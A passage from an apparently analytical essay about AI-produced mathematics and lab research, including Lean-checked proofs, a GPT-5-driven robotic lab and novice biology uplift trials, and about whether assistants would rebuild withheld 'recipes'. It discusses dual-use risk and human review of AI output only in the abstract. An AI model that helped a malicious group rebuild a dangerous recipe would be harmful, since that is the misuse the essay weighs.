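But the statements contain 218 definitions written specially for them, even where Lean's shared library already had a standard version. The disputed statement contains 22 of them. To confirm that it expresses Connes's conjecture, someone would need to be an expert on the algebras involved, fluent in Lean and willing to spend days checking another organisation's claim. OpenAI's records describe the whole project as "agent-reviewed", which Kallel and El Louadi take to mean that no human specialist checked the statements.

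They argue that no software could fully check whether a formal statement matches an informal question, because the software would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to check that version.

The argument is persuasive, but Kallel and El Louadi's account of the dispute is puzzling. A critic claimed that the groups in the proof lacked a property that the conjecture requires. But Kallel and El Louadi say the Lean statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, a proof that Lean accepts should have answered the objection, and any remaining doubt would concern the other definitions. They take no position on whether the result is correct.

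The comparison with May also rests on two cases from one company, as they acknowledge. They count five authors on the May paper, but it lists nine. The correct figure supports their view that expert attention is scarce, because it took nearly twice as many specialists as they thought to understand that single result. But OpenAI published ten results on different subjects at once in August, so mathematicians would probably have needed longer even if the statements had been easier to check.

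### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", meaning that its speed would become infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a blow-up and that Lean had checked the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In their solution, an outside force pushes the fluid, which the institute's rules allow.

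The agents took 88 hours, but people found the 166-page paper hard to use. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, quotes several specialists who believed the proof but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it did not separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how the main idea fitted with other work. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

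Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, called it "a terribly written paper". He admitted that his own results on related equations, which were rushed and partly written by AI, were not very well written either, but said that at least their introduction contained all the key ideas. An introduction like that is close to what a principle-only answerer would provide, and a specialist who wants to learn from a proof may find it more useful than 100 pages of correct calculation.

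Even a well-written proof might have had little direct practical use. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their calculations work, and that a blow-up would not radically change their methods. He was more concerned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of new mathematics. Buckmaster was more hopeful about applications, telling NPR that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and the lift on aircraft wings. Both placed the value in the methods people might learn from a solution, rather than in knowing whether a blow-up exists.

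On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up with no outside force. The paper depends on numerical data that they had not yet released. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked the claim. The Clay institute said of OpenAI's version in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it won't consider any solution for the prize until it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

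### The Riemann hypothesis

Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that certain zeros of what is now called the zeta function all lie on a single line. If they do, the count of prime numbers stays as close as possible to a formula that estimates it. Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

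He said that his work with Claude had also produced more than 250,000 pages of text, which he had not released. Reading them at 50 pages a day, a very fast pace for research mathematics, would take almost 14 years. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

Alpöge had chosen the general approach, and Claude had supplied key steps. He wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and his summary of them "might make zero sense". A few days later he said the code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first. He expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

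Reports differ on what outsiders had confirmed. On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library, and the organisation that develops Lean jointly certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. The newsletter Understanding AI reported on 24 November that a group of independent mathematicians had run several proof checkers on the code. But on 25 November, Hindustan Times wrote that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement matched the real hypothesis. The newspaper seems to have overlooked the joint certificate, which covers the statement and which it had quoted three days earlier.

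The Riemann statement was probably also easier to check than the disputed one from August. The hypothesis is short, and Lean's library already defined the zeta function. If Alpöge used that definition, his readers did not have to work through pages of new ones. Kallel and El Louadi advise using library definitions wherever they exist.

Mathematicians were at a much earlier stage in understanding the proof. Understanding AI judged it too long and rough for anyone to know whether it contained ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere. Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent sure that it was correct, but said that what mathematicians had really wanted to know was why the hypothesis was true. Few of them had doubted it, so they learned little from confirmation alone.

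Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, and wrote that the work on the hypothesis could now begin. Calegari's view assumes that somebody will work to understand the proof. If nobody does, it could end up stranded, as Carter fears AI discoveries in general could be. Mathematicians might also find an explanation in a separate 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which they are still working through.

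### How much of this applies to an answerer

These four cases are not enough to conclude that AI proofs are getting harder to understand. The reports on the Navier–Stokes proof came two weeks after its release, and those on the Riemann proof came within five days. Mathematicians had had much longer with the unit distance proof, and nine experts had rewritten it before most people saw it. We would need to look again after a year or two to see whether the later proofs are really harder to understand.

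A more basic difference is that these proofs are complete derivations without a clear principle, while a principle-only answerer would give the main idea and leave out the details that make it work. People who are good at finding the idea in a long proof may not be as good at working out the details from the idea alone, and none of these mathematicians had to try. Sawin saw that one prime was enough after reading the whole argument. We don't know whether he would have found a proof if someone had told him only to use larger and larger number systems.

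Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could take an unpublished proof by an AI system, give its main idea to some groups of specialists and only the problem to others, and record how long each group takes to find a proof. They could also use Schut and colleagues' method to compare grandmasters who read a description of a concept with grandmasters who study examples of it. Such experiments would show how much a principle helps people who have to work out the rest.

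These cases would still leave operationalisation untested. A mathematician who understands a proof has nothing more to do, and a Go player can use a new idea in the next game with the same stones. Only the physicists had to build anything, and they already had suitable equipment. Nobody in these cases faced the difficulties that delayed fusion power or the ammonia plant in Alabama.

These cases may also understate how well people could understand an answerer, because its purpose would be to explain. AlphaZero's developers trained it to win, and OpenAI's agents were trying to solve a problem. Gómez-Serrano's complaints were mostly about exposition, which a system designed to explain should do much better.

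Laboratory scientists would find verification harder than mathematicians do. Once Lean has accepted a proof, mathematicians can spend years working to understand it without worrying that it contains a mistake, provided that the statement is right. Lean could also check that a formula for a superconductor's critical temperature follows from a set of equations, but not that the equations describe a real material. If a chemist followed the answerer's principle and the first fifty samples failed, only more experiments could show whether the principle was wrong.

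## Whether AI assistants can bridge the gap without giving out the recipe

A chemist whose first fifty samples had failed could give an AI assistant the answerer's principle and the laboratory's records and ask what to try next. A good enough assistant might help the chemist make a working material years sooner. But the more useful its help, the more of the withheld recipe it would supply.

### How much of the recipe each kind of help rebuilds

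An assistant could explain the principle, derive its consequences, design experiments, diagnose failed ones, or run the equipment. Suppose again that one of a million candidate compounds is a superconductor, and that the principle leaves 1,000 of them worth testing. Identifying the superconductor then takes 10 yes-or-no answers instead of 20.

An assistant that only explained the principle would supply none of those 20 answers. It would put what the answerer had already said into words a particular reader found easier.

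If an AI assistant worked out the principle's consequences, it could check all million compounds against the principle's condition and list the 1,000 that meet it. That list would be worth 10 of the 20 answers. The principle already implies the list, but chemists might need years to produce it themselves.

An assistant that designed experiments would choose which of the 1,000 compounds to make first and use each result to choose the next. The assistant and the laboratory's measurements would together supply the other 10 answers. Troubleshooting would supply the rest of the recipe, which is how to make the compound. That includes the furnace temperature, the cooling rate, and which impurity ruined the first fifty samples.

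Running the equipment would add little to the recipe itself. But an automated laboratory records every step, so its log of a successful run would be a complete recipe that another automated laboratory could follow. The laboratory would also do much of the work that now requires manual skill.

### Filling in the steps of a proof

The clearest evidence on whether AI assistants can derive consequences comes from mathematics. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that uses general-purpose coding models to translate research papers into Lean. Theo has to fill in the steps that published proofs leave to expert readers, because Lean doesn't accept proofs with those gaps.

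It begins by defining any concepts that Lean's library lacks. It tests each definition by trying to prove well-known facts about it, much as programmers test the parts of a program before assembling them. It then breaks the paper's proof into smaller and smaller statements until it can prove each one.

Theo formalised the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and found a gap in one published proof. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also gave it the formal statements, without proofs, of 32 problems chosen at random from a benchmark based on the Putnam competition for undergraduates. It proved all 32 without internet access, at an average cost of about $5 each.

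Theo has one model translate the Lean code back into English and others look for differences from the original, but people still had to check the formal statements, as with other Lean proofs. For five of the seven papers, Theo also assumed some earlier results instead of proving them.

A research paper contains far more detail than a principle, so this work shows mainly that an assistant can fill small gaps. But AI systems have also proved famous conjectures, which shows that they can find whole arguments. In mathematics, where nothing needs to be built beyond the derivation, assistants can already supply much of what an answerer that gives only principles would leave out.

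### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

Laboratory work is harder to automate, but one project has automated most of the steps. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture containing the contents of broken-up cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports the results for a fluorescent protein that biologists often use in tests.

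GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Software checked that the robots could carry out the design, the robots mixed and measured the samples, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, about 40 per cent less than the $698 another group reported. The comparison relies on that group's published figures.

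*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the problem, the goal and the limits on the experiments, and prepared and loaded the materials. When the robots dispensed some liquids unevenly, Ginkgo's staff changed the stock solutions and tested them by hand. GPT-5 asked for several enzymes, most of which the team could not buy.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the other group's paper, and also improved the DNA and the cell extract. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Michael Jewett, who led the other group, called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But GPT-5 had suggested one of his most important savings, replacing a costly ingredient with a cheaper one, before it saw his paper.

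OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science. The robots it describes saved time by running many reactions at once, though each reaction still took about 20 hours. Running experiments in parallel would help less when a single experiment takes years.

The project ended with a recipe, a list of ingredients and amounts, so an assistant of this kind would rebuild everything the answerer had withheld. But the project had an easier task than most users of an answerer would, because it started from a working method and could measure success within a day or so. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that such laboratories cannot yet work as general scientists without supervision. It describes a 2025 study in which skill at answering questions about a field did not reliably carry over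 to laboratory work.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The GPT-5 project had experts and robots. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI assistants do for people with neither. The study recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. The participants worked alone on laboratory tasks for eight weeks, with safety training but no technical teaching.

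The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers later estimated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

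Other measures suggest a modest benefit. On the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each task before getting stuck. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

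Many of these novices failed even though they could ask for complete instructions, which is more help than an answerer that gave only principles would offer. In one task the models often got specific details wrong, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work conveys tacit knowledge better than text does.

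This result is some evidence that assistants help outsiders less than they help trained researchers, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the trial had no group of trained researchers for comparison, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case.

### More code but few more releases

Software developers have used capable AI assistants longer than most laboratory scientists have, and researchers can count what the developers produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI tools at each stage of the work.

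| Stage | Output with AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Recorded changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

More new apps also appeared in several large online stores, but people did not spend more time using new apps overall, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to do the later work, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

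Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In Jones's model of research, that corresponds to a θ of −3 instead of the −1 he uses. If machines became infinitely productive but took over no new tasks, research could then become at most about 1.7 times as fast, instead of 2.25 times. Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply outside software, and a laboratory might have more or fewer steps that only people can do.

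*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a single company, found a larger gain, but it took time to appear. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month. Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, the researchers attributed a 1.46-fold rise to AI.

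Developers' output rose by only about 12 per cent when they first used the tools, and the gain grew with use. People therefore seem to need practice with an assistant before it helps them much, as Pedota's account of AI and absorptive capacity would suggest. The gain was also much larger in newer codebases than in older ones. Laboratories with old equipment and untidy records might likewise gain less than those built for automation.

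### The dilemma

The methods that Theo and the Boston laboratory used work whatever the result is for, so an assistant able to turn any harmless principle into a recipe could do the same with a dangerous one. If assistants are weak, people wait decades for many of the benefits, but strong assistants bring back the risk that withholding recipes was meant to remove.

The answerer's operators may also have no control over the assistants. A company could run its answerer strictly while other companies sold assistants to the public. The rule's protection would then depend on the best assistant available to someone who intends harm, and would weaken whenever a better one appeared.

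The dilemma is less severe if assistants know much less than the answerer. The argument for withholding all recipes was that overseers could not judge a superhuman chemist's procedures, but human experts have a fair chance of judging the work of an assistant that is only about as good as they are. People could pair a superhuman answerer with such assistants and get some of the speed while still being able to judge the recipes.

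But I don't expect this arrangement to be stable. A familiar procedure can have a new result when a superhuman principle determines which compound to make. The recent proofs in mathematics also suggest that assistants may not stay at the human level for long.

### Whether the two delays are equal

Without assistants, people absorb the principles slowly, which delays misuse as well as benefits. These delays don't cancel out, because benefits usually require more steps once somebody has a recipe. A medicine has to pass trials, get approval and reach hospitals, while a person who intends harm needs no approval and may need to succeed only once.

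Suppose honest laboratories need 12 years to turn a principle into a recipe and another 8 for approval and wide use. A malicious group has less money and has to work in secret, so suppose it takes 36 years. These figures, like the effects of the assistants below, are invented.

| | Honest recipe | Wide benefit | Malicious recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Year 12 | Year 20 | Year 36 |
| Assistant makes everyone 6 times as fast | Year 2 | Year 10 | Year 6 |
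| Assistant makes honest laboratories 6 times as fast, and the malicious group twice as fast | Year 2 | Year 10 | Year 18 |

Without an assistant, the benefit arrives 16 years before misuse becomes possible. If an assistant helps everyone equally, misuse becomes possible four years before the benefit arrives, because the assistant doesn't shorten approval and spread. If it helps honest laboratories much more, the benefit still arrives eight years before misuse becomes possible. The order matters most when the benefit is a defence, such as a treatment for the harm that the same principle makes possible.

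A lot depends on who gains most from assistance, and the evidence is mixed. The novices in the biology trial gained little, but Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers, and He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. None of these studies tested a small group with real expertise, which would be the most worrying case.

The asymmetry between helpful and harmful uses also varies by subject. A railway can adopt a better scheduling method without a clinical trial, for example, and some kinds of harm require a factory. Where a benefit can spread immediately and harm needs large-scale production, a strong assistant would help honest users more than malicious ones.

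Delay also does harm. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by ten years would mean a million fewer lives saved. If misuse would kill 50 million people, the delay would save lives on average only if it cut the chance of misuse by more than 2 percentage points. A rule that delayed 20 such treatments would have to cut the chance by more than 40 points. A rule that covers every principle also delays the use of all the harmless ones, so the case for it is much stronger where a large share of the principles could be dangerous.

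Delaying misuse is also much more valuable if people use the time to prepare, for example if governments spend ten years improving monitoring and treatments.

### Assistants that only teach

One compromise would allow assistants to explain the principles and set exercises but not to propose compounds or procedures. They would then reconstruct almost none of the recipe, but most of the delay would remain. In the eight biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed, reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses took only about 9 per cent of the time.

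An assistant can also give out the recipe while teaching a principle. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero learned from worked examples, but a worked example of the problem a chemist is trying to solve is a recipe. Examples from older problems would be safer, but they would help less when the new principle had little in common with them.

An assistant that holds back the recipe and makes students do the work might also leave them better able to develop recipes themselves. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, and had not saved significant time.

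### Assistants restricted to certain fields

A second compromise would allow full assistance in fields such as battery materials and forbid it in fields where misuse could be catastrophic. It would preserve most of the benefit in the permitted fields. The restricted fields would benefit less, and they would probably include parts of medicine, where many people hope to gain the most.

Fields also overlap. The Haber–Bosch process was used to make both fertiliser and explosives, so a regulator in 1909 would have struggled to classify it as agricultural or military. A superhuman answerer could make this problem worse, because a new principle might connect two subjects that nobody had thought were related.

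It may be easier to restrict what an assistant can use. In the Boston laboratory, GPT-5 could design experiments only with materials on a list, and people decided which of its suggestions to add. The team did this so that the robots would get workable designs, but other laboratories could use a similar list for safety. They couldn't make discoveries that needed an unlisted material until somebody approved it, and the list wouldn't restrict assistants used elsewhere.

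### Human review before operationalisation

A third compromise would have specialists examine each principle before anyone, human or machine, tried to turn it into a recipe. They could approve the superconductor and block anything that looked dangerous. This targets the risk more precisely than a ban on whole fields, but it takes time from experts, who are already scarce.

Suppose a panel can review 50 principles a year and researchers submit 200. After five years, 750 will be waiting. The panel can let the queue grow, reject some unread, or review each one less carefully.

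He and colleagues studied a company under such pressure, where each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of code changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so its thinner reviews may have been good enough. But nobody can take back a dangerous recipe once it has spread, as a company can with a bad code change.

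More money might attract more reviewers. The economist Filipe Campante argues that hard-to-check AI output makes human experts more valuable, even as it makes their work harder. He and his colleagues showed readers of a German newspaper how hard it is to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. The readers then trusted the newspaper less but visited it more, apparently because they needed a reliable source more than before.

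Campante adds that testing can take the place of understanding, as it does in drug trials. Testing can show whether a recipe is effective, but it can't help a panel decide whether anyone should develop the recipe at all, because the test would require the recipe. The reviewers would have to foresee the danger from the principle alone, and they might be unable to do that for the most advanced principles.

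### Competition and systems that act

All three compromises require people to use a less capable assistant than they could have. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen gave a reason to doubt that they would do so. A tool AI gives information and leaves the actions to people, while an agent AI acts for itself. Gwern argued that competition would favour agents for two reasons.

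An agent's more obvious advantage over a tool is speed, since it does not have to wait for a person to read and approve its advice. An agent also becomes better at answering questions because it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run, and how long to think about a problem, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it.

The Boston laboratory illustrates both. GPT-5 chose each round of mixtures itself, and the robots tested about 24 times the 1,231 mixtures that the earlier group had tried. The software company also behaved much as Gwern would predict, moving most of its review to machines when human review became the slow step. A firm whose assistant only taught would struggle to keep up with a competitor whose assistant ran the laboratory.

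The argument is weaker where the law determines how quickly a product can reach the market. If approval and spread take eight years for everyone, a firm that gets its recipe in one year instead of two reaches the market after nine years instead of ten. If a rule applies to every competitor, obeying it also doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage. But such a rule would have to cover every country where a rival could set up a laboratory, and Gwern's argument suggests that the reward for breaking it would grow as the agents improved.

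### Heidari and Mohseni's test

A society that allowed capable assistants would still have to decide which parts of research to give them. Heidari and Mohseni consider this question assuming that AI is better than people at the core tasks of science. They begin with an oracle that gives correct answers without explaining them, nearly the opposite of an answerer that gives only principles. In their view, science exists partly so that people can understand the world together and pass that understanding on.

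One proposed test has two parts. First, researchers should delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results without AI, and will keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

The test allows AI assistants to help a good deal. An assistant could suggest a thousand hypotheses, as long as a named researcher took responsibility for the one the laboratory pursued. It could also do much of the work of checking results. But new researchers should carry out their own experiments until they are competent, because otherwise the skills would disappear when their teachers retired.

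An obvious objection is that this could cost lives. If AI working alone would cure a disease years sooner, patients would die while researchers made sure they understood the cure. Heidari and Mohseni give four replies:

- The test governs what scientists may record as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors could give a drug that had passed its trials, as they did with anaesthetics and lithium, while researchers worked out why it was effective.
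- Using something that nobody understands makes it harder to foresee and correct its effects.
- People's survival could depend on being able to repair or replace the systems they rely on.
- In an extreme emergency, society could put speed first.

For such emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni propose an urgent-need track, in which AI could do the research before anyone understood it. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to agree democratically. Researchers would disclose the decision and prioritize understanding the results afterwards. People would still choose the goals. Heidari and Mohseni admit that a drawback remains, because effort spent explaining a drug that already works can't go toward finding the next one.

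The first reply is convincing for a drug that exists. It does not help patients whose drug has yet to be developed from a principle, and an answerer that gives only principles would leave many patients in that position. The test was also not designed to prevent misuse. A laboratory could satisfy both parts, with every researcher understanding every step, and still produce a dangerous recipe.

An adapted urgent-need track could let an answerer release a recipe during an epidemic, for example, under the same four conditions. The recipes people wanted most urgently might also be the hardest to check in time. Legislators would have to agree beforehand on who could authorise a release, because a vote held after the epidemic began could take longer than the research it was meant to speed up.
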